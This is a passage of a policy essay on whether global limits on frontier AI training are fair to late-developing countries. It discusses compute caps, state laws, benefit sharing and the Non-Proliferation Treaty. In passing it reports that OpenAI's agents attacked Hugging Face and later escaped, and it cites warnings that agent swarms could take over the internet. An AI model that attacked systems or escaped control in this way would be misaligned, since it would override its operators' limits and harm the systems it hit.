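If the cap in the example doubled every year, the follower would need about five years to reach it. By then it could train at 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than thirty times the fixed limit. A rising cap delays equality but leaves more room to grow. The follower can catch up only if the cap rises more slowly than the follower's compute grows. A cap that rose fivefold a year would preserve the hundredfold gap permanently and barely constrain the leader, which was already growing at that rate.

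AI Futures Project suggests another kind of rule that moves with the frontier. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The leader could not use its newest model for this research, while a developer that relied on other companies' published models, already a year old, would be unaffected. Of all the designs, this one probably binds leaders most and followers least, although it does not stop anyone from training a larger model.

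A licensing requirement also applies to the leader first, but its effect after that depends on the examiner, whose tests are poor. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes the evaluation of dangerous capabilities as an immature science, and notes that the British government's AI institute said its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. When nobody can say exactly what passing requires, a company with a long record and a large safety staff will persuade an examiner more easily than a newcomer will.

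AI Futures Project thinks the best regime would have outside assessors estimate how much risk each company creates and would set a legal maximum on that risk. It concedes that this system is more vulnerable to government malice than a limit on computing power, which applies equally to all frontier companies. A newcomer from a country with few allies in Washington or Beijing has more to fear from biased assessors than OpenAI does.

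Export controls restrict countries that are behind, while the exporter's own companies go on training as before. Amodei defended them in January 2026 on the ground that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as seeing "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" during that period. The argument that frontier limits bind the leaders first therefore cannot justify export controls, whatever their merits.

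### Rules that incumbents already face

Some of the rules of 2025 and 2026 fall mainly on incumbents. The most demanding American one is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), enacted in 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue over $500 million. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first law in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers. The annual audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

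Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2027, it generally may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. That resembles a licence, but the developer doesn't have to convince anyone that the model is safe. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts the penalty for disclosure failures at up to $1,000 a day. That is at most $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of $500 million, which a company of that size could treat as a small running cost.

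New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but neither New York nor California requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test for systemic risk and report serious incidents. The follower in the example would come under the European rules after 1.4 years and the American rules after 2.9.

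Crowell & Moring notes that the American state laws cover any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. A Kenyan company that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and offered it in Chicago would have duties under Illinois law, but would be exempt from the audits until its revenue passed $500 million. That revenue test is a sensible way to spare newcomers, and an international treaty could copy it.

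Incumbents have also stopped some of their own work. After its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It paused training again in September, after another escape, and then scrapped the release of a new model. Parrack estimates that forced pauses, failed training runs and the cancelled release have set the company back by weeks to months. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) also reports that nearly 1,400 people at frontier AI companies signed a call for the tools needed to pace the automation of AI development.

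All this shows that legislators and companies are willing to put the first burdens on incumbents, but it is weaker evidence that incumbents are giving up much. The three American laws and the European one set no ceiling on training, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would shift the race with China by perhaps 1 or 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. The estimate is meant to reassure Americans, but it is less welcome to a late developer because it implies that the leaders have sacrificed very little so far.

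These national laws and private decisions also do not amount to an international regime. According to Leicht and Singer, a general slowdown would require the companies to agree on what to limit and how to check compliance. The US government would have to support them, partly because coordination between competitors may break antitrust law. President Trump has shown no interest. Singer adds that the science of verification is still young. A late developer that signed a treaty in 2026 because the leaders had already bound themselves would be relying on restraint that is mostly still at the planning stage.

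### Pacing that preserves a lead

The best evidence against the frontier-first argument comes from an incumbent who wants limits. Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on his own website on September 12. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He worries that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

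His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says pacing does not mean halting training.

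So far this supports the reply, since the burdens fall first on Anthropic and its rivals. But Amodei also says coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Kumari reports that he treats the lead as a limit on the slowdown, because Chinese projects could pass American companies if they slowed by more than their lead. He also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He thinks such measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

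A slowdown that ends before anyone overtakes the leader is designed to leave the order unchanged. AI Futures Project says that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It estimates the American lead at four to eight months and thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. In the example, the leader would lift the cap in the third year, just as the follower catches up.

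Parrack argues that the leader might not even have to give up any of its lead. On his estimate, an American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could therefore spend twice as much as China on research, increase its lead, and devote the rest to safety and security. He offers this as a reason Americans can slow down. If he is right, a limit on the rate of research could bind the leaders first and still leave them further ahead.

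Chinese officials and state media read the essay in much this way. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei asks for restrictions to slow China down while accepting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* (Chen) reports that the state-backed Global Times said the plan's real aim was to exclude China from AI governance.

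China is a rival incumbent, so its objections are no less self-interested than Amodei's proposals. Still, Xiang has identified a real tension in the plan. Amodei can answer that he fears both AI that nobody controls and AI controlled by an authoritarian government. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. Someone with both fears can consistently want to slow the race and keep the same leader, but can't then tell other countries that the limit favors no one.

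The essay aims its restrictions at China, and its reason for them doesn't apply to Ghana or India. A democratic late developer might even gain if Washington restricted chips only for China, but it has no guarantee of that. Kumari warns that if access to chips and models comes to depend on alliances, countries outside the two powers may have to live with decisions they did not make. A late developer that hosts data centres used by Chinese companies could soon fall under the restrictions.

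### When the reply holds

The charge assumes that rule-makers gain from the limits they set. A limit that binds the leaders first answers this only if the leaders actually stop where everyone else would have to. The limit therefore can't exempt incumbents, and it has to cover their next training runs, including those for their own armies or intelligence services. If it is set below models that incumbents already have, they should have to retire those models, or other countries should be free to match them.

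The leaders' existing systems also need some limit on further improvement, since a company could otherwise use its idle chips to improve them. The nine-month rule for AI research would provide part of that limit. Limiting ordinary use would be a mistake, because clinics and small firms in poor countries rent these models and would lose access at the same time as customers in California.

If the limit takes the form of a licence, no company should hold one permanently. Licence holders would have to reapply at fixed intervals and pass the same published tests as newcomers. Otherwise the companies that were ready in the first year would become a recognised class of holders, and having applied first would not make that arrangement much more acceptable to other companies.

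No rule in force in 2026 meets these conditions, mainly because none caps frontier training. A treaty that fixed a cap at 10^26 FLOP, restricted AI-assisted research and had no military exemption would come close. Under such a treaty, a country like India could plausibly match the leaders in model size within a few years, though it would still have far fewer chips to run its models on.

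## Third reply: capabilities can be shared without sharing frontier training

Even a cap that applies equally to leaders and followers does little for the many late developers that have no prospect of reaching it. A more relevant reply for them is that they can get what they need from AI without training frontier models. A nurse in a rural clinic wants a diagnostic tool that works on her patients, whether or not her own government trained the model behind it. An international regime could restrict the training of new frontier models while guaranteeing everyone the use of capable existing ones. If that access is enough for development, the limit does not close the path to it, and the second premise of the charge fails.

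### What changes hands

Researchers call such arrangements benefit sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They distinguish three things that a rich state or company could share:

- resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods
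- access to finished systems, through applications, programming interfaces or models that anyone can download
- money, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them

The reply relies on access and money. Training a frontier model requires chips and engineers, so a regime that capped training while supplying both would undermine its own cap, unless the recipients stayed well below it.

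Dennis and colleagues also find three motives for sharing. Some people want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to have a say in how the technology develops. States with frontier companies may simply want partners, markets and support for their own rules. Sharing access to a good model can help a country grow, but it does much less for a government that wants sovereign capability, meaning the ability to train, run and change advanced AI without another state's permission.

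Sharing also might not add anything, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were already available in most countries by early 2025. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this passive spread through markets from deliberate mechanisms such as the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. If a firm in Accra can already buy a model's services with a credit card, a treaty guaranteeing access adds only the guarantee, which could still be valuable if someone is obliged to honour it.

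Money would be a clearer addition, though perhaps a small one. Suppose frontier companies earned $500 billion a year and gave 5% of it to people in extreme poverty. Dennis and colleagues put their number at nearly 700 million, so each would receive about $36 a year.

### Who pays and who decides

Dennis and colleagues leave open who should be responsible for what. They recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as paying for basic digital infrastructure, and settling the rest in a forum where the recipients are represented. Other proposals are more definite, but under this one no state or company has a defined duty that it could breach until the forum settles the rest.

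Trager and colleagues (2023) propose certifying countries that oversee AI well. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, certified states would restrict AI trade with uncertified ones. The reward for good oversight would therefore be continued trade rather than a subsidy. The suggested threshold for regulation is 10^24 FLOP, the size of the follower's current training run in the earlier example, so that country would need to satisfy the certifiers immediately. Certification also wouldn't oblige companies to sell at prices clinics can afford.

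*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) deals with supply more directly. It describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would pool money from member states and international development programmes to buy or build AI systems for people the market serves badly. The Collaborative would work with local businesses, charities and governments to identify what those people need.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a joint international project, created by treaty, to develop advanced AI. A related plan by Miotti and Wasil would let only this consortium train models above 10^24 FLOP. Member states would give up their own frontier training and receive a fair share of the consortium's benefits. This is the third reply in its purest form, but the benefits go only to participating members. The need to prevent misuse may also restrict who can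 work at the consortium, so a late developer might receive the consortium's products without having any citizens employed there.

*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) sets out more modest ideas for India's AI summit, which came from a workshop at Oxford in September 2025. The main one is a public infrastructure initiative modelled on India's digital payment system. India's national supercomputers could house the first hub, which would give partner countries computing credits, host multilingual models and train officials and developers. Signatories of the summit's declaration would commit to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

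The workshop's other proposals cost less. Companies could pool patents or license them on easier terms to poorer countries, as drug makers have done with some medicines. Researchers from those countries would document where AI had helped or harmed people there. Countries with a common need, such as computing power or a reliable electricity grid, would form coalitions to meet it.

| Proposal | Who pays | What arrives | Who decides | If someone defaults |
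|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Each state, for its own oversight | AI trade with certified states | The certifiers | An uncertified state loses trade |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Members and development programmes | AI systems for neglected needs | Members, with local partners | Deliveries shrink with the budget |
| Multinational consortium | Member states | A share of the benefits | The consortium's governing body | Whatever remedy the treaty provides |
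| Public infrastructure hub | India, at least for the first machines | Computing credits, models, training | The host and its partners | The partners have a broken pledge to complain about |

The most definite penalty in the table falls on a country that fails to satisfy the certifiers. A late developer would want an equally definite penalty for a supplier that stops delivering, and would have to negotiate for it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that current trends could exclude billions of people from AI's benefits, and that existing governance lacks systematic mechanisms to deal with this.

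### The economics of adapting a model

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, argues at length that countries can grow without training frontier models. If they couldn't, even a well-kept promise of access would be a poor substitute for training their own. The report expects five American companies to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital in 2026, which is more than Argentina's annual output. Using the models that such spending has already produced is cheap, because serving an extra customer costs the owner very little. The price of processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) with a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 by late 2024, a drop of nearly 300 times. These prices are for a fixed level of ability, and the newest models cost more.

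The Bank advises adopting existing tools and then adapting them. Unadapted tools can fail badly. ChatGPT recognises only 10 to 20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. A medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests to Nigerian clinicians.

Adapting an existing model can be cheap or very expensive. At the cheap end, developers connect the model to a database of local documents, as Buenos Aires did so that its WhatsApp assistant could explain more than 1,300 government procedures. Fine-tuning goes further and changes some or all of the model's parameters by training it on a small specialised dataset. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers. Continued pretraining gives an existing model new knowledge by training it on a large new dataset. Nearly 200 people from more than 60 institutions in 15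 countries built Latam-GPT this way, starting from Meta's Llama 3.

This list shows that a guarantee of use can be too narrow. Someone with only hosted access, meaning use of a model that runs on its owner's computers, can connect the model to a database, but continued pretraining requires the model's parameters. By the Bank's count, the share of notable new models that developers release openly fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. A regime that promised late developers only a chatbot subscription would fall short of what the Bank recommends, so supporters of this reply should also promise a right to modify models.

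The most expensive option is to train a model from scratch. India's government gave one company, Sarvam AI, more than 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for six months to do this. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 4,000 of them running at 40% of that speed could do about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in six months. Sarvam's actual training runs may have been much smaller, but a country with this many chips could train a model using 25 times a threshold of 10^24 FLOP and still stay below 10^26. A low threshold would therefore restrict national language models as well as frontier models, and this reply depends on treating the two differently.

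The Bank says that countries can reduce their dependence on suppliers by buying AI products and services from several other countries. It acknowledges that these may not work together and that the buyer may face conflicting foreign rules. It doubts that full independence is practical, since a local data centre still needs foreign chips. As a compromise, it prefers running open models on computers that neighbouring countries share.

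In Ghana, a mathematics tutor that works by text message produced nearly a year's worth of extra learning in eight months, at about $5 per student. But the Bank also says that there is little evidence of faster growth or better public services at scale, and that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, 68% of schools have no consistent internet connection. Those schools would benefit more from internet cables and power lines than from any promise about frontier models, and rich countries could pay for both without waiting for a treaty.

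### Is this charity that the giver can withdraw?

A critic can answer that shared access is a favour the giver can end whenever relations sour. Dennis and colleagues themselves warn that a powerful state could use benefit sharing to push a weaker one into policies against its interests. The worry has a precedent in Washington's 2026 order suspending Anthropic's frontier models for foreign nationals. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) adds that export controls make countries less able and less willing to cooperate on AI safety. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, which would benefit from looser controls. The claim is still plausible, because a government that withholds chips for strategic reasons will have trouble persuading others that it would never withhold models.

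Defenders can reply that under a treaty, a country gets something in return for the favour. In the earlier invented example, joining a limit that others already kept left a country worse off by 0.095 years of national income, but was worth a combined 0.95 years of national income to 190 others. If all the countries had equal incomes, any payment between those two figures would leave both sides better off.

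A country that doubts delivery needs a larger promise to accept the limit. If it expects only half of the promised benefits to arrive, and the limit binds it regardless, it needs a promise of 0.19 years instead of 0.095. A clause that frees it from the limit as soon as deliveries stop would bring the required promise back down, because a supplier who stopped halfway would have delivered half the benefits and received half the restraint in return.

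That clause would help, but the two sides would still be unequal, because a company can cut off a foreign customer in an afternoon, while a country that regains the right to train frontier models could need years to find the chips and engineers. The country would do better to ask for benefits that are hard to take back, such as money paid upfront or downloaded models, although the Bank points out that downloaded models go out of date, which matters most in fraud detection and cyberdefence. The objection is therefore strong against hosted access alone, but much weaker against hosted access combined with these other benefits.

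### Use without training, and the value chain

Critics can also argue that a country that only uses AI will stay poorer than the countries that sell it. Friedrich List made much the same argument about British manufactures.

The World Bank offers a strong answer for most countries. On current trends, it expects AI's productivity benefits to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. About two-thirds of that gap exists because advanced economies use AI more widely, and the rest because more of their jobs suit it. Neither cause depends on which country trained the model. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, said that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026).

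But this calculation includes what users gain from AI and leaves out what its owners earn by selling it. A country could improve its clinics every year while paying more abroad each year. The Bank is gloomier about who earns the money, finding that the industry is creating opportunities in developing countries but only a few firms capture the value. In 2023 some Kenyan workers who labelled training data earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour, barely above the minimum wage. Each customer's interactions also strengthen the seller by providing data to improve the next model, which then attracts more customers.

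A cap on frontier training would still let countries do more than rent a chatbot. They could make and design chips. Malaysia spent decades assembling, testing and making ordinary chips before one of its companies launched a fairly advanced chip of its own design in August 2025. Local firms could also sell applications built on other companies' models.

The Bank's full slogan, however, is "adopt, adapt, and then advance", and advancing means working at the frontier. The National (2026) reports that Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the Bank's report, cited the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as economies that show how to go from adopting AI to advancing it. The Bank thinks this last step is relevant only to a few countries with enough resources, and those countries would lose the most from a training limit. So the Bank's evidence supports the third reply for Ghana, but it suggests that for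 India or the Emirates, adaptation is partly preparation for something the limit might forbid.

The third reply is also much weaker without the second, because it matters whether the limit binds the leaders. If they stop at the cap, people who adapt their models will be working with something close to the best AI in existence, and a good local product could compete with the leaders' own. If the leaders go on training, every adaptation immediately starts to fall behind, and the owners of the newest models set the terms.

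### Payment or entitlement?

A state could share AI's benefits in exchange for something, such as other countries' acceptance of a training limit. People have often read the NPT's promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology this way. A state could also share the benefits because it owes them to people whether or not their governments accept a limit. It could share the same models for either reason, but the terms would differ.

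In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They contrast obstetric forceps with Volvo's three-point seat belt. A family of London surgeons devised the forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while mothers and babies died for lack of them. Volvo let other manufacturers use its seat belt without paying royalties, and the design spread quickly.

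Their case combines five arguments: human rights, the great good that technology can do, the luck of where a person is born, the collective growth of knowledge behind every invention, and the injustice of the global economy. The legal basis for the human rights argument is Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits.

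Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the human-rights argument has limits. AI is not yet necessary for securing most basic rights, it is unclear whether states or technology companies bear the duty, and the argument weakens once people's basic needs are met. They suggest delivering AI through a mixture of open release, free services, state provision and coordinated global action, but say that they offer no detailed roadmap. So nobody in particular has to pay, no institution decides, and a person who receives nothing can complain on moral grounds but cannot go to court.

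The entitlement still affects any bargain over limits, because whoever owes access, rather than selling it, can't add new conditions. If sick people in a country have a claim to an AI tool that would save their lives, they keep that claim even if their government refuses to sign a treaty. Danger can justify withholding a particular system, such as one that would help build a biological weapon, but not a mathematics tutor. This justification applies to unsafe users in every country, whether or not the country has signed.

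A similar problem arises with access that countries already buy. Certification backed by trade restrictions would make this trade conditional on meeting a new standard. The certifiers would see continued trade as an incentive, but to a country already buying the services, it would look more like a threat to take them away. That threat may be justified if the country's weak oversight endangers others, but the certifiers could hardly call it sharing.

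A workable division would treat tools for basic health, schooling and disaster warning as owed to every country, whether or not it signs the treaty. Cheap computing for industry, early access to new models and a share of company profits go beyond basic needs, so states could more fairly offer them in return for restraint. The other four arguments might extend what is owed, and a late developer would have good reason to press them. But even if only the basic tools are owed, a treaty that offered a tuberculosis-screening tool in exchange for a signature would make a country bargain for something its people could already claim, and would give it nothing extra for its restraint.

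## Fourth reply: nearly every state joined the unequal Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is openly unequal, since only five of its members may keep nuclear weapons, but almost every country has joined it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' overview, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, counts 191 parties. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* counts 190, probably because it leaves out North Korea, and lists India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan as outside the treaty.

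Defenders of AI limits conclude that inequality alone does not stop governments from accepting a safety treaty. If the danger is grave enough, states will tolerate a treaty that lets only some of them hold the technology. An equal treaty may attract fewer states. A newer agreement that bans nuclear weapons for everyone had 74 ratifications in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*.

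### Five holders and a closing date

Article IX(3), in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, instead of listing the five by name. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, when it was too late to qualify. Members can't easily admit a sixth holder, because Article VIII requires every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to approve any amendment.

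An AI treaty that followed this approach might recognise only states where a developer had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP before January 1, 2027. If no developer in India had done so by then, India would not qualify even if it built the world's largest data centre in 2028.

Under Article I, the holders promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make them, accept them or seek help in making them. Article III also requires the non-nuclear states, but not the holders, to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of their nuclear material goes into weapons. A training limit could hardly copy that arrangement, since inspectors who visited only countries without frontier developers would have almost nothing to inspect.

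In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members that can help others develop it must do so, with particular regard to poorer regions.

Article V resembles current proposals for sharing AI even more closely. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Non-nuclear states could not have the devices for this, because any such device is also a bomb. The article promised these states the benefits of the explosions at a low price that excluded research and development costs. Much as with hosted access to an AI model, the holder would keep the dangerous technology and use it to provide a service. Non-nuclear states never received this service, because governments gave up on peaceful nuclear explosions.

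Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The article also set an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would extend the treaty either for a fixed period or indefinitely. On May 11, 1995, they extended it indefinitely. The parties still hold review conferences, and Article VI obliges them to negotiate on disarmament, but the five nuclear-weapon states no longer have to win an extension.

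### Why would a state without the bomb sign?

Scholars disagree about why so many states joined. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts their explanations into national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on membership, and domestic politics. He thinks that several causes usually work together and that research has not yet settled how much each one matters. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, defends the older view that security best explains why states start and abandon weapons programmes.

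The security explanation is most convincing for neighbours who fear each other. Suppose building a bomb lowers a state's welfare by 2 units. If only one of two neighbours arms, it gains an advantage worth 1 unit and the other loses 5. If both arm, each loses a further 1 unit to the danger of war.

| Net result for a state | Neighbour abstains | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
| It abstains | 0 | −5 |
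| It builds | −1 | −3 |

Each state prefers not to build nuclear weapons if it trusts its neighbour not to, but will build them if it lacks that trust. Inspections can provide it. This differs from the earlier example of a worldwide AI limit, where a distant country did slightly better by staying out whatever the others did.

In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, describes how states obtained this assurance. By joining the NPT and a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone, a country could show its neighbours that it was not seeking the bomb. He adds that the United States protected allies who gave up nuclear ambitions, while the Soviet Union suppressed those of its own allies. Exporters of nuclear technology tightened their rules, and the threat of sanctions or military force made cheating riskier. Over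 time, a norm against acquiring the bomb took hold, and he suspects that it mattered more than any of these other factors.

Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) argues that the treaty had two conflicting purposes, which many accounts conceal by presenting it as a "grand bargain" in which non-nuclear states gave up weapons for energy technology and a promise of disarmament. Some negotiators wanted to prevent a small nuclear power from setting off a war between the large ones, while others wanted to end the large powers' own arms race. A state that wanted to prevent such a war could welcome a treaty that left the five nuclear powers armed, but the treaty promised much less to a state that wanted to end the arms race.

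The energy half of the bargain is also disputed. A 2009 statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann found that NPT membership on average made no difference to whether a state received civilian nuclear technology, or even made a cooperation agreement less likely. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) suggests that such averages may miss the important cases, in which the threat of a fuel cutoff worked. If a state ratifies because it fears losing its fuel, the supplier never has to cut it off, so the threat doesn't appear in the data.

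### South Korea and Japan

O'Mahoney used diplomatic records to study three countries that ratified the treaty soon after India's nuclear test of May 1974. Of the three, only South Korea had a weapons programme to give up. President Park Chung Hee had been taking steps towards a bomb since 1970, and by late 1973 he had a $2 billion plan to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. He also wanted to buy Canadian reactors.

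Canada had supplied the reactor behind India's bomb and did not want that to happen again. In January 1975 its foreign minister wrote to Seoul that Canada would export a reactor to South Korea only if it ratified the NPT. South Korean diplomats at the IAEA, who had met any mention of the treaty with a blank look, suddenly began asking about its inspections. On February 26 a Canadian diplomat learned that Park had decided to ratify, and South Korea did so on April 23.

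Many scholars credit American pressure for the ratification, but O'Mahoney points out that Park made his decision before the US Senate resolution of March 7 that sought to delay a reactor loan. South Korea continued its weapons programme for more than a year and a half after ratifying, until American threats and poor technical progress ended it in December 1976.

Japan signed the treaty in 1970 but took six years to ratify it, partly because of advice from Washington. In January 1972 President Nixon told Prime Minister Sato that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", and then asked him to forget the remark. Henry Kissinger later assured Sato that this was still American policy. After India's test, right-wing politicians in Tokyo began to argue openly for keeping the option of building nuclear weapons. They could point to American plans to sell reactors to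 Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty, as evidence that Japan could get fuel without joining.

The Ford administration then changed course and repeatedly told Tokyo that it wanted Japan to ratify. In September 1975 Kissinger added that ratification would simplify exports of nuclear equipment. The main exporting countries met in London that November to coordinate stricter rules, and Japanese industry became convinced that future supplies depended on the treaty. Japan ratified on June 8, 1976.

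Park was pursuing a bomb and signed to get a reactor. Japanese leaders were mainly worried about fuel, though some wanted to keep the option of a bomb. O'Mahoney's evidence does not suggest that either government had come to think the division between states with nuclear weapons and those without was fair. The evidence is more explicit for Italy, his third case, where Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained that uranium suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification of the NPT".

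These were holdouts in the aftermath of a crisis, so they are the cases where one would most expect strong pressure. By contrast, states in Latin America and the Caribbean drew up their own treaty against nuclear weapons in the region in 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature, and all 33 countries there eventually signed it. That is good evidence that many states wanted the prohibition for its own sake, though it doesn't show that they wanted an exception for the five recognized nuclear powers.

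### Joining is not agreeing

The treaty has 191 parties despite its inequality, but that doesn't show that they regarded the inequality as justified. A government that thinks a treaty is unfair may still sign it because it needs uranium.

The figure also leaves out the states with the strongest reasons to refuse. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. Together with South Sudan, which also never joined, they have about a fifth of the world's people. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal, announced it again in 2003, and later tested a bomb. If an AI treaty followed this pattern, more than 180 countries that were never going to train a frontier model might sign it, while the few that were going to train one stayed out or withdrew.

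India had a principled case against the treaty. RANE's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at 50* (2018) counts it among the post-colonial countries that championed nuclear disarmament, and the NPT legitimised the existing nuclear states while it barred new ones. The cutoff in Article IX(3) rewarded states for testing early rather than for behaving well. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, became a lawful nuclear state because it had tested its first bomb in 1964. India, its neighbour, could join only by promising never to acquire nuclear weapons. A critic of AI limits could make almost the same argument, because the date on which a country's companies reached 10^26 FLOP doesn't show whether anyone should trust that country with frontier AI. The argument is weaker as a defence of India's own arsenal, which did not make the system any fairer to states that still had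 no nuclear weapons, such as Bangladesh.

States can resent the treaty for decades after joining it. Iran was still a party in November 2026, but withdrawal had become a serious possibility after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that a hardline faction called for withdrawal on October 24. The faction complained that the treaty divides states into haves and have-nots, and argued that recent wars proved Iran's need for a deterrent.

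On November 12 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal from the treaty, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quotes a senior lawmaker as saying that parliament would act quickly once the state decided. Iran is not a neutral judge of the treaty, since it once ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it. But more than fifty years after Iran joined, its politicians can still use the treaty's inequality as a reason to leave.

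Defenders can point to the treaty's results. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. A treaty can make its members safer even if they dislike it. If the NPT helped prevent even one nuclear war, a citizen of Ghana has gained from it, however little say Ghana had in choosing the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

That is a better argument than the number of signatures, but the treaty was only part of the cause. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a "white picket fence" and attributes later restraint to alliances, export controls, threats and norms as well. An AI treaty would need some equivalent of each. Incumbents could press countries to sign, for example by withholding chips and models until they did. But critics of AI limits already object to that kind of pressure, and using it successfully would not answer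 them. The NPT's history is decent evidence that powerful suppliers can get an unequal treaty signed, but much weaker evidence that other states have a duty to sign one.

### Is frontier AI enough like a bomb?

Even if the NPT's history is read fairly, its lessons might not apply to AI, though the comparison has prominent supporters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an equivalent of the American nuclear regulator (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. On that view, as with nuclear weapons, the danger grows with the number of people who have the technology.

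Other supporters borrow more selectively. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that the NPT shows how a shared norm can stigmatise dangerous practices, but notes that private companies, not governments, lead AI development. Robichaud finds three lessons in the nuclear record:

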